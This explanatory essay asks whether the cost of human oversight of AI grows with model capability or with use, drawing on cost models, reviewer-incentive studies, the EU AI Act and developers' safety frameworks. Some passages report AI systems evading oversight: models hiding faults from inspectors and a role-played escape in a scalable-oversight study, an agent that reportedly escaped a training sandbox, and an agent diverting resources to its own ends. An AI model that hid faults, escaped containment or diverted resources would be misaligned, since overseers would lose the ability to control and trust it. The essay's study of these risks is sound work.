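# What drives the cost of human oversight of AI: model capability or practical use?

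## What is an oversight cost, and what could it grow with?

Human oversight of AI is the work people do to understand what an AI system does and to check, correct or stop it. Its cost is the time those people spend and the money paid for that time. Suppose engineers at a software company review every change a coding model proposes before it goes into the product, and the company then switches to a better model. The manager has to decide whether to hire more reviewers, because the new model writes more code, or to move some of them to other work, because the code contains fewer mistakes. More generally, the question is whether oversight cost grows with what a model can do or with what people use it for.

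Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which describes how the company now develops its Claude models, gives a real case of this kind. In the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and Claude wrote most of that code. Human review became a new bottleneck. Anthropic now has an automated reviewer read each proposed change before it enters the codebase, and estimates from past records that such a reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. The company cautions that counting lines of code overstates the gain in productivity, but a superfluous line takes a reviewer as long to read as a useful one. The hours engineers spend on the automated reviewer's findings are an oversight cost, while the computing power that runs it is counted separately.

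Writers define "oversight" differently. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) reserve "control" for limits that people set in advance and for intervention in real time. They use "oversight" for governance and for review after the fact, and call the two together "supervision". Someone designing a safeguard needs that distinction, but a wider sense of "oversight" that covers both is more useful for discussing costs, because an hour of an engineer's attention costs the same either way.

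People can oversee an AI system before its release, while it runs, or after it has produced something. Before release, they run evaluations, which measure what a model can do, and red-teaming, in which testers try to make it fail or misbehave. During operation, a person may approve each step of an agent (an AI system that uses tools to take actions over several steps) or step in only after an alarm. Afterwards, people review logs, correct bad decisions and hear appeals. Code review falls between the last two stages, because the model has finished its work but the change has not yet taken effect. Manheim and Homewood discuss a similar case, a factory line with a human inspector at the end. Management can treat the inspector as outside oversight of an automated process or as part of a larger system, and the costs are the same either way.

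How oversight costs grow depends partly on when the oversight happens. A company tests a model roughly once per release, however many people use it, but it pays for approvals and reviews with every action or output.

### Oversight needed and oversight done

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, supply a vocabulary for separating the oversight people pay for from the oversight a use of AI needs. They write about the automation of AI research, but the terms carry over to other work. In their definition an actor has oversight to the extent that it understands a process and exercises informed control over it to get the outputs it wants. *Oversight demand* is how much oversight the process needs. *Oversight capacity* is the ability to provide it, which includes expertise, staff time and monitoring tools. The *oversight gap* is a difference:

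oversight gap = oversight demand − oversight achieved

The formula leaves out capacity because capacity does not guarantee oversight. A company can employ enough skilled reviewers and still approve changes without reading them, because reading them costs money or because nobody insists. Staff hours alone are not capacity either, since extra hours from someone who cannot follow the code add to the cost but provide very little oversight. Manheim and Homewood observe that further review can make up for a reviewer's slips but not for a failure to understand the system.

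According to Chan and colleagues, demand for oversight could fall as AI takes over more of the work if the systems make fewer errors than the people they replace. It could rise if they make more errors, if they produce more work that needs review, or if each decision carries higher stakes. Error rates depend a good deal on ability, while volume and stakes depend mostly on use, so these factors give some support to both answers to the manager's question.

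Chan and colleagues track changes in demand but don't set its absolute level, because people would trade safety against speed and money differently. A budget shows only what somebody chose to pay for, so it can't be used to set that level either. A hundred hours of review a week may be more than a hobby project needs but far too little for software that sets drug doses.

It is hard to infer how much oversight a project needs from how much effort people put into it, as open-source AI projects show. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) examined pull requests (proposed code changes that await review before being merged) from 224 organisations. Between the first quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, regular contributors increased the amount of code they submitted by a median of 183 percent. Among pull requests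 with no detectable AI use, the share reviewed by someone other than the author held at about 80 percent, but reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 46 percent of their early level.

The share stayed the same while comments per line halved. Since output nearly tripled, reviewers may have written as many comments in total as before, or somewhat more. None of these figures shows how much review the code needed, because code gets fewer comments both when it is cleaner and when nobody reads it closely. Records of reviewers' hours have the same weakness. Chan and colleagues use time spent on oversight to measure how much oversight people perform, and treat more frequent defects in AI-written work as a sign that the gap is widening.

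### Measures of ability and of use

The most familiar capability metric is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a score. SWE-bench, a common programming benchmark, gives the model a real open-source codebase and a bug report, and the model has to write a change that fixes the bug and passes the project's tests. According to Anthropic, scores rose from low single digits to near the maximum in two years. Once scores are that high, the benchmark can measure little further progress. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a Capabilities Index. Since September 2024, when the first models trained to reason at length appeared, the highest score on the index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without such reasoning.

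A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, which the evaluation group METR usually sets at 50 percent. According to Anthropic's summary of METR's results, Claude Opus 3 had a horizon of about four minutes on software tasks in March 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of twelve hours two years later. A model fails half the time on tasks at the edge of its 50 percent horizon, so with a twelve-hour horizon, a reviewer may receive more than a working day's worth of work that is as likely to be wrong as right. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they grow.

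Other metrics describe a model's training. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to make the model, is a loose measure of its presumed ability. In December, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations each, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. He added that people tend to overestimate the figure.

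Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. If the model gave probability p₁ to the first piece of text that in fact came next, p₂ to the second, and so on over N pieces, then

loss = −(1/N) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N), and perplexity = e^loss.

Lower perplexity is better. A perplexity of 5 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely continuations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* using the measure to compare developers and inform shared safety standards. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss is an excellent research tool but leaves out reinforcement learning. Models learn to write code, among other things, in that later stage of training, so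 it would matter to a manager of code reviewers.

The choice of capability metric affects what it means for an oversight cost to grow with capability. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. An oversight budget that tracked loss would have had to change its growth rate sharply in February 2026, while one that tracked Epoch AI's index would have changed in September 2024.

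Practical impact is the effect a system's work has on the world: how much of that work there is, how much harm an error does, and whether anyone can undo it. The same model may choose a colour for an internal dashboard and change the code that charges customers' cards on the same afternoon, and its benchmark scores don't distinguish the two jobs. Volume is the easiest part to measure. To assess the stakes, Chan and colleagues suggest listing which actions an AI system may take and what human approval each requires. They warn that practice can differ from the written list, and that a very reliable system might need less oversight than its permissions suggest. The value of the work is another rough indication of the stakes. Anthropic compared about 400,000 sessions of its coding agent, Claude Code, with freelance job postings and estimated that the typical task's value rose by about 25 percent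 between October 2025 and April 2026. But a task's market price is an imperfect guide to the harm a mistake can do, since an error in a cheap change to a login page can lock out every customer.

Ability and use tend to rise together because people hand more work to better models, so their effects are hard to separate. But they don't always rise together. In August 2026, according to The Daily AI Digest's *D.A.D. Week In Review* (2026), Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for many Claude Code subscribers, so that a classifier approves most of the agent's actions instead of the user. A change like that lowers the share of actions a person checks even if the model stays the same. Anthropic also describes a "deployment overhang", meaning that its models can handle more autonomy than people currently give them.

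### Counting the hours

A simple equation keeps these influences apart:

H = F + sum of (n × s × t)

H is the total of human hours over some period. F is the fixed number of hours spent assessing the model itself, for example in evaluations before release. For each kind of output, n is the number of outputs, s is the share that a person checks, and t is the hours per check. The sum runs over kinds of output because a company may read every change to its payment system but only one in ten changes to its documentation. The equation is true by definition, so it cannot show what causes what, but it is useful because anyone who predicts rising oversight costs has to name the term that will rise.

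Greater capability can change every term, often in either direction. A more capable model may need more or harder tests before release, which raises F. It may produce more work, which raises n, or need fewer attempts to get a piece of work right, which lowers n. If it makes fewer errors, people may check a smaller share of its work, which lowers s. Each check takes less time when the code is clearly written and more when it is long and unfamiliar. Use mainly affects n and s, because people decide how much work to hand over and which results to check. The second decision depends on whether a check costs less than the errors it is expected to prevent.

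This example uses invented figures for the software company and leaves F aside. The company's old model proposes 200 changes a week, and engineers spend half an hour checking each one, for a total of 100 hours. The better model proposes 270, which take 135 hours to check at the same rate. The company then decides that people need to check only the 54 changes that touch payments, and the total drops to 27 hours. If a reviewer can give 25 hours a week to this work, the company needs four reviewers at first, then between five and six, then slightly more than one.

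How many of those hours the better model accounts for depends on the order of events. With every change under review, the new model adds 35 hours a week. If the company had first limited checks to the same one-fifth share, the old model's changes would have taken 20 hours a week and the new model would have added only 7. The order doesn't affect the percentages, because the terms multiply. The new model raises the hours by 35 percent, and the narrower rule cuts them by 80 percent. The 35 percent itself depends partly on use, since somebody had to give the model enough work to produce 270 changes.

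The drop to 27 hours also doesn't show whether demand changed. Each week, 216 changes now go into the product unread. If one in twenty contains a fault, about eleven of them are faulty, and the company has widened its oversight gap unless those faults do little harm.

A company may also check a smaller share of its outputs as volume grows. This can work when reviewers only want to detect systematic problems. If they check k outputs drawn at random from a large stream, and each would fail inspection independently with probability f, the chance of finding at least one failure is 1 − (1 − f)^k. Bodkin and colleagues calculate that 17 checks give a 99 percent chance when a quarter of the outputs would fail, and 90 checks give the same chance when one in twenty would. The chance does not depend on the size of the stream, so a company that doubles its output can keep to 17 checks and spend no more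 hours on review, though most individual faults will go undetected.

Total cost and cost per output can move in opposite directions. If the better model's code is clear enough to check in 24 minutes, full review of 270 changes takes 108 hours a week. Each change takes a fifth less time to check than with the old model, but the weekly total rises by eight hours. Suppose instead that the company gives the better model only 100 changes, all harder, and each takes 45 minutes to check. Checking each change then takes 50 percent longer than it did with the old model, but the total falls to 75 hours. Anthropic reported that between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on its staff's most challenging tasks doubled, and human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. That is a 39 percent drop per session, but total interventions would still have risen if the number of sessions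 grew by more than 64 percent.

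## Why might a more capable system cost more to oversee, or less?

One reason a more capable model may cost more to oversee is that it takes on longer tasks and produces longer results, and a reviewer has to follow the whole of a result to judge it. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical study of how AI systems discover new knowledge, allows for checking effort to grow faster than the length of the output. For example, if effort grew with length to the power 1.5, a program four times as long would take eight times as long to check.

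A more capable system can cost more to oversee because its work is harder to judge and there is more of it. Thousands of people can mark a model's answers to school mathematics, but only a few specialists can judge a new argument in their field, and their time is expensive. As production gets cheaper, more work reaches them. According to *NOVA*, when checking costs much more than generating, the pace of discovery depends mainly on how fast results can be checked. In that case, a faster generator mostly adds to the work waiting to be checked.

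### When the overseer is weaker than the system

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how much it matters that an overseer is less able than the system it watches. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent from getting away with something. They rated the players on the Elo scale, which comes from chess and turns a rating difference into a chance of winning:

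overseer's chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(D/400))

Here D is the opponent's lead in rating points. An overseer 400 points behind in the game itself wins about one time in eleven.

A lead in general ability matters more in some oversight games than in others. In debate, where a judge picks between two models arguing opposite sides, greater capability improved the performance of judges but not of debaters. In a game about hidden faults in computer programs, the side hiding the faults gained more from general ability than the side looking for them. Stronger models had an advantage there because they produced more faults that worked, but they were no better at getting a working fault past the inspector.

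From these results, Engels and colleagues calculated how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points ahead in general ability if the overseers could work through the best number of intermediate models. It would succeed 51.7 percent of the time in debate, 13.5 percent in a party game about finding a hidden culprit, 10.0 percent in the hidden faults task and 9.4 percent in a role-played escape from an AI company. The overseers were models of the GPT-4o generation rather than people, and chances of success can't be converted into hours. The figures do suggest that the same ability gap could be manageable in one kind of work and very expensive in another.

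The method of checking matters too. In *FormalJudge* (2026), language models that judged whether an agent was deceiving them became less accurate as the agents grew larger. Judges that only extracted facts and left the reasoning to a logic solver stayed above 90 percent accuracy.

### Cheap work and scarce checkers

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, built a theory of the whole economy on the idea that AI work gets cheaper while human checking does not. For each task they compare two costs:

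cost to automate = difficulty of the task ÷ (computing power × accumulated knowledge)

cost to verify = expert's wage × feedback delay ÷ expert's experience

A task's difficulty is roughly how much someone would have to measure to do it well. Knowledge includes public knowledge and a company's private data. As computing power and knowledge grow, the cost of automating a task falls towards zero.

The feedback delay is the time it takes to find out whether a result was right, which is milliseconds for a compiler error and years for a venture capital investment. A long delay is expensive in this model because the checker remains answerable for the result throughout, even if reading it took an hour. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can often foresee the outcome, but experts also charge more. If wages rose with experience to the power 1.5, a checker with twice the experience would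 cost about 41 percent more per check, despite working faster.

A firm automates a task when doing so costs less than a person's wage. It can afford to verify the result when verification costs less than the budget it has for that task. Catalini and colleagues get four zones from these two conditions:

| | Verification within budget | Verification over budget |
|---|---|---|
| **Automation cheaper than a person** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
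| **Automation dearer than a person** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

Suppose a person does a task for $200. Automating it would cost $500 and verifying the result would cost $300, but the firm can spend only $150 on verification. The firm leaves the task to the person. Computing power then grows tenfold, which cuts the cost of automation to $50, while verification still costs $300. The task has moved from the Pure Tacit Zone to the Runaway Risk Zone, where the firm has a strong reason to automate it but can't afford to check the result.

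Verification gets harder over time for two more reasons. When AI takes over junior work, fewer people gain the experience that checking requires. Developers can also use the remaining experts' corrections and review notes to train systems that replace those experts.

This is mainly a prediction about the oversight gap. In the example, the firm spends nothing on verifying AI work before or after the improvement, although it needs a lot of oversight afterwards.

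The prediction depends on several assumptions, some more plausible than others. The basic formula for the cost to verify does not include the model's capability, yet better models can write clearer code and can also check code, as Anthropic's automated reviewer does. Catalini and colleagues consider AI checkers and let their cost fall with computing power, but expect them to create false confidence because they share blind spots with the systems they check. They assume that this effect is large and do not estimate it. Its size matters because two checkers that each miss 30 percent of errors would together miss 9 percent if their misses were independent, but 30 percent if they missed the same errors.

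The feedback delay doesn't necessarily grow as AI systems become able to do longer tasks, either. A programming job that would take a person twelve hours may come with tests that run in minutes. Catalini and colleagues accept that checking work can be much easier than doing it, as in protein folding and mathematical proof. The pessimistic forecast fits work such as corporate strategy better, since an AI system can produce good quarterly figures long before anyone knows whether the strategy was sound.

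Their prediction that verification will decline assumes that wages stay fixed when experience is lost, which makes each check more expensive. If wages instead rise faster than experience, the same formula makes checks cheaper when experience declines, because less experienced checkers charge so much less. A shortage of experts could still push wages up, but the model takes wages as given, so it leaves out this effect. Whether skill will decline is also uncertain. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, cite evidence of weaker unaided performance in colonoscopy and aviation, but none of it isolates the cause.

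The model treats the verification budget as a sharp cutoff, but a real firm can sample or skim outputs. Catalini and colleagues themselves expect firms to ration expert attention by sampling. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) instead uses a cost curve on which the first small amount of verification costs almost nothing, so an owner whose AI agent diverts resources to its own ends always gains by buying some verification.

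The assumption about trustworthiness is harder to accept. In the model, the harm from unverified work depends on how well the systems follow human intentions, and they do this less well as automation outpaces verification, unless people put in more effort. People who expect oversight to become cheaper start from the possibility that a more capable system makes fewer mistakes on its own, but the basic equations don't include that possibility.

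### Fewer errors and better-directed checks

A model that makes fewer errors gives reviewers less to correct. It can also save them time by marking the outputs that are likely to be wrong. Suppose 5 of every 100 outputs are wrong. If the model marks 20 as doubtful and these include 4 of the 5 errors, a careful reviewer can find most of the errors by reading a fifth of the outputs.

Accuracy alone is a poor guide to how much review a system needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a 76 percent reliability target, people had to review 39.2 percent of one system's work and 29.6 percent of the other's. This could happen if one system's doubtful answers were easier to spot. *The Oversight Game* (2025) supports the general idea by proving that, under certain structural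 conditions, a person can keep oversight of an agent to a minimum without giving up safety guarantees.

An explanation from the system can also shorten a check if it is accurate. Otherwise, it gives the reviewer one more thing to check. Help from a second AI system is not always useful either. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, the economist Alex Moehring describes a study of hundreds of radiologists. The AI tool alone did better than about three-quarters of them, but radiologists with the tool performed about the same on average as those without it. Those with the tool gave its predictions too little weight and overlooked that they and the tool often relied on the same information.

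How people use the time saved on each check depends partly on how well they judge the system. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, model a worker with limited time who decides how much effort to put into each project. If the worker judges the AI's ability correctly, they respond to a better system by putting less effort into each project and taking on more projects, and total output improves. A worker who overrates the AI cuts effort too far, and over some range a more capable system makes the combined results worse. A worker who underrates it still gains from improvements, but more slowly.

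### When a check pays for itself

Both sides of the argument are about quantities that a simple rule can combine. Let e be the share of outputs with an error, d the share of those errors that a checker catches, L the loss from an error that gets through, and c the cost of a check. Without a check, the expected loss per output is e × L. With one, it is e × (1 − d) × L, plus the cost c. The check pays when

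e × d × L > c

Suppose a $50 check catches 80 percent of errors. If 5 percent of outputs contain an error and each error costs $1,000, the check prevents $40 of expected loss and isn't worth buying. If the company then uses the same model for work in which an error costs $10,000, the check is worth $400. If a better model later reduces the error rate to 0.5 percent, the tenfold drop in errors offsets the tenfold rise in the cost of each one, and the check is worth $40 again.

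Under the same rule, a check is worth its cost when the stakes exceed c ÷ (e × d). For the $50 check, this threshold is $1,250 when 5 percent of outputs are wrong and $12,500 when 0.5 percent are. A company that keeps giving its models the same work will therefore check less and less of it as they improve. If the stakes of the work rise as fast as the error rate falls, the company will keep checking the same share, and its total hours of checking will follow the volume of work.

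The detection rate d matters as much as the other terms. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also describes a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They were confident but missed silent defects because they ran generic checks that were not designed to expose those faults. If d is really 0.4 instead of 0.8, the $50 check on the $10,000 work is worth $200 at the higher error rate and $20 at the lower one. A low value can therefore reflect a poor check rather than safe work. In that case, the company may do better to buy a different kind of check or keep the AI away from that work.

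Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, give a fuller version of the same calculation. They subtract the cost of redoing a faulty task, allow for the chance that the worker's own attempt will fail, and separate the worker's interests from the institution's. In their numerical illustration, turning a failure into a success is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the institution, and the institution counts only three-tenths of the worker's effort as a cost to itself. A worker who is neither lazy nor too trusting of the AI may therefore stop checking while the institution still wants checks to continue. Small differences in a worker's ability to spot errors can also make the worker switch abruptly between doing a task by hand, delegating it with checks and delegating it without them.

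A firm's interests conflict with everyone else's in a similar way, which is why Catalini and colleagues expect unverified deployment to be profitable. Suppose the firm bears only a tenth of the harm its errors cause. At a 5 percent error rate and $10,000 of harm per error, the $50 check prevents $400 of expected harm, but only $40 of that would fall on the firm, so it rationally skips the check. Stricter liability would change the decision even if the model, the error rate and the reviewer stayed the same.

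### The price of attention

The break-even rule treats the cost of a check as fixed. Economists who study incentives argue that it rises as errors become rarer, because a reviewer who almost never finds anything has little reason to look carefully. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* sets out a formal model in which a better AI gives its overseers more reason to stop paying attention. In later work, summarised in Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this problem the human-AI contracting paradox.

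A small example shows how the paradox works. An employer cannot see how carefully a reviewer reads, so it pays a reward R for each final output that turns out to be correct. Careful reading costs the reviewer effort that she values at $5, and it catches 80 percent of errors. If she approves everything unread, she earns R with probability 1 − e. If she reads carefully, the probability is 1 − e + e × d. Careful reading therefore adds e × d × R to her expected pay, and she will do it only if

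R > 5 ÷ (e × d)

The reward has to exceed $125 when 5 percent of the AI's outputs are wrong, and $1,250 when 0.5 percent are wrong. Because nearly every output is correct, the employer pays the reward for nearly every output. Its cost per output therefore also rises about tenfold, even though the effort of reading one output is still worth $5.

Under this pay scheme, the break-even rule implies that careful review is worth paying for at the higher error rate only if each error costs more than about $3,100. When errors are ten times rarer, that threshold rises roughly a hundredfold, to about $312,000.

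Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, proved a general version. If pay is a linear function of accuracy and the reviewer is indifferent to risk, the expected payment has to grow at least in proportion to 1/e, where e is the error rate. Under any other scheme based only on accuracy, the payment still grows without limit as errors disappear. But the lower bound they prove for such schemes grows much more slowly, rising by about 77 percent for a reviewer indifferent to risk when the error rate falls from 5 to 0.5 percent.

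These proofs assume that payments can't be negative. If the employer could fine the reviewer for each missed error, the fine would have to grow as errors became rarer. But she would seldom pay it, so the average cost of employing her could stay close to the value of her effort. Few people would accept a job with fines that large. The model closely fits someone who labels data for a fee per item. It fits a salaried engineer less well, because an engineer who approves a bad change may have to repair it and explain it to colleagues.

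An online fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, supports the claim about effort. People put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction, though the experiment didn't test how much extra pay would restore it. Effort may also drop abruptly, as it does in the theoretical paper *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026), where people keep up full effort until the AI's reliability passes a threshold.

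Yin and colleagues propose that the employer plant known errors in a small share of the work and pay a bonus for catching them, a remedy that does not depend on the AI's natural error rate. With planted errors in 2 percent of the outputs, a bonus of $312.50 would be just enough to make careful reading worthwhile for the reviewer in the example. The expected bonus is then $5 per output, however good the AI becomes. The employer must also pay for making the planted errors, which have to look like real ones, or the reviewer will learn to watch only for them.

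*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) reports experiments in which bonuses adjusted to the situation improved the joint performance of people and AI, but also increased mental load and led participants to complete fewer tasks.

According to Wharton, firms facing the paradox may delay adopting a better system, rely on it without review and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people alert. Oversight would be cheaper if the system's weaknesses were predictable. If all the errors in the example fell within a known tenth of the outputs, half of those outputs would be wrong, and a reward of just over $12.50 would be enough to make the reviewer read them carefully.

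## Do laws and company policies tie oversight to a model's abilities or to its use?

A firm that bears only part of the harm from its errors will do too little checking, and regulation can make it do more. Such rules need a criterion for who has to do the checking, and legislators and AI companies mostly use either what a model can do or what it is used for. A duty based on ability usually falls on the developer and adds to the fixed hours F, while one based on use usually recurs with every decision.

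### Both triggers in one law

The European Union's AI Act ties oversight to both abilities and use. Most of its duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) explain in *Regulating AI Agents* that a system can be high-risk because it serves as a safety component in a product that EU law already regulates, or because its intended use falls within one of eight listed areas, such as access to education or the administration of justice. Neither criterion depends on how capable the system is. Recruitment is also on the list, so a crude statistical model that ranks job applicants is high-risk, while a frontier model that drafts the recruiter's slides is not. Software that only puts application forms into a standard format can also be exempt, because the Act excludes some narrow procedural work.

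Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to their own tendency to trust it too much, override its output and stop it. The oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Ability matters only indirectly, because a more reliable system may pose less risk and a more capable one may receive more autonomy.

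The Act sets a minimum number of reviewers for one use. When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other biometric data, nobody may act on the match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. If each person takes six minutes per match, confirming a thousand matches takes 200 hours, even if the model's error rate is halved.

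These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation, delayed them. It took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. The trade federation Leaseurope gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those inside products. The delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the law firm Cuatrecasas, and so includes Article 14, which is in section 2.

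Separate rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Article 51 covers models that pose "systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. The law presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can add models below that threshold. Developers of these models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. In December 2026, the Act requires developers to test their most powerful models but does not yet require employers to have anyone oversee systems that rank job applicants.

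Under Article 51, the Commission can also consider how many people use a model when deciding whether to add it. The Act presumes that a model has a large effect on the market once it is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

One advantage of training compute is that a developer can estimate it before the model exists. But a compute threshold can miss important models. SB 53, California's 2025 frontier AI law, set its threshold at 10^26 operations. McCandlish's disclosure suggests that most Claude models released in 2026 fall below that threshold, if Anthropic counts compute the way the law does, although some of them advanced the frontier. They could still be well above the European threshold.

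The best argument for tying oversight to a model's abilities is that nobody can list a general-purpose model's uses in advance. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that AI agents are not necessarily high-risk under the Act, even though most count as AI systems. An agent sold as an office assistant might both book flights and sort job applications. Its developer can't foresee every task, but can test before release whether the underlying model would help someone make a biological weapon. Testing beforehand is especially important if the developer plans to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because nobody can recall them later.

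Use-based rules can require oversight of a weak model in a dangerous job without burdening a strong model in a harmless one. They can also account for circumstances that affect how well a model works. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run a vending machine. With improved models and a second agent acting as chief executive, the business did much better in Anthropic's own offices. At the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. A capability score would have been the same in both places. The losses were small only because running a vending machine is a low-stakes job.

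### What the developers' own policies require

The leading developers' voluntary safety frameworks rely mainly on a model's abilities. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that the policy began as a set of if-then commitments. If a model passes a capability threshold, such as one for biology relevant to making weapons, Anthropic has to put matching safeguards in place. An earlier version allowed the company to deploy a model that was far enough below every threshold. The company could also deploy a model that had passed one if it had added a stricter set of safeguards, called ASL-3, and confirmed through a further assessment that they were enough.

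In March 2025, Anthropic split its threshold for AI research into two levels, one for fully automating entry-level AI research and one for dramatically accelerating AI progress. Version 3.0 of the policy, published in February 2026, restructured the framework. Anthropic has since published a report on the overall risk from its models, and METR reviewed the report.

Developers often can't easily tell whether a model has passed a threshold. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied the ASL-3 safeguards without having established that the model needed them, because it could no longer rule out that the model had passed the threshold for weapons. Testers can stop assessing a weak model once it fails an easy test, but a model close to the threshold requires harder tests and more of the experts' time. The fixed cost therefore tends to rise with ability even before a model crosses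 any threshold.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version) tracks abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model rated "High" in one of these areas needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one rated "Critical" also needs them during development. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version) also covers harmful manipulation. Before publicly releasing a model that has reached one of the framework's "critical capability levels", the company reviews a safety case, which is a structured argument that the risks are acceptably low. Google DeepMind extended this review to large-scale internal use for models with advanced abilities in AI research.

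Deployment therefore matters even in frameworks whose thresholds concern ability. A developer can give a model to its own staff before the public, or relax a restriction for vetted customers such as vaccine researchers. Use also affects the cost of running a safeguard, even when the model's ability is the reason for having it. Suppose a model passes a weapons threshold, its developer adds a filter that flags one conversation in 10,000, and an analyst spends six minutes on each flagged conversation. Review would take ten hours a day if the model handled a million conversations daily, and a hundred hours if it handled ten million.

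### Should safety rules concentrate on deployment?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue for paying much more attention to how people deploy AI. A new ability affects the world only after companies build products with it and organisations adopt them. They expect this to take decades, partly because organisations are cautious when mistakes could do serious harm. They also argue that the model is often the wrong place to prevent misuse. A request for a persuasive email usually doesn't show whether the sender is a salesperson or a fraudster, while an email provider can see where the message came from and how many people received it. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI systems. If they are right, oversight costs will rise mainly as AI spreads, and a rule based on capability scores will often misdirect oversight.

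The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagreed in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). It argued, among other things, that adoption can be fast even in sensitive fields, because professionals such as doctors and lawyers started using chatbots without waiting for their institutions to decide how. Rules that apply only to officially approved uses would not cover much of this use.

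Some dangers also arise before any customer has the model. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped from a training sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). An email filter or a hospital's approval process can't help with such an incident. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that training an agent with access to tools is itself a use, and that rules should cover it. That would be reasonable, but the developer would still have to decide which training runs are dangerous enough to watch closely, and the model's abilities are an obvious criterion. Their argument is more convincing for harms such as fraud, which require many further steps in the outside world, where someone can intervene.

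### A limit based on perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* that developers agree to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin, the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

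Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress with perplexity, which they call OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". They do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers comply, or what would happen to those that did not.

Pachocki had already suggested common limits based on loss and other measurements. In Kaplan's summary, a developer would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a particular milestone. Developers would then have to increase their capacity for oversight before the need for it grew. Much of the cost would come from safety research and delayed products rather than hours of review. OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and it wants shared rules so that cautious developers don't fall behind.

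Kaplan supports shared measures but has three objections to relying on loss. The first is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports his figures in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit based on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

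Kaplan also objects that developers could game the measure by changing their training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. If a limit covered only pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

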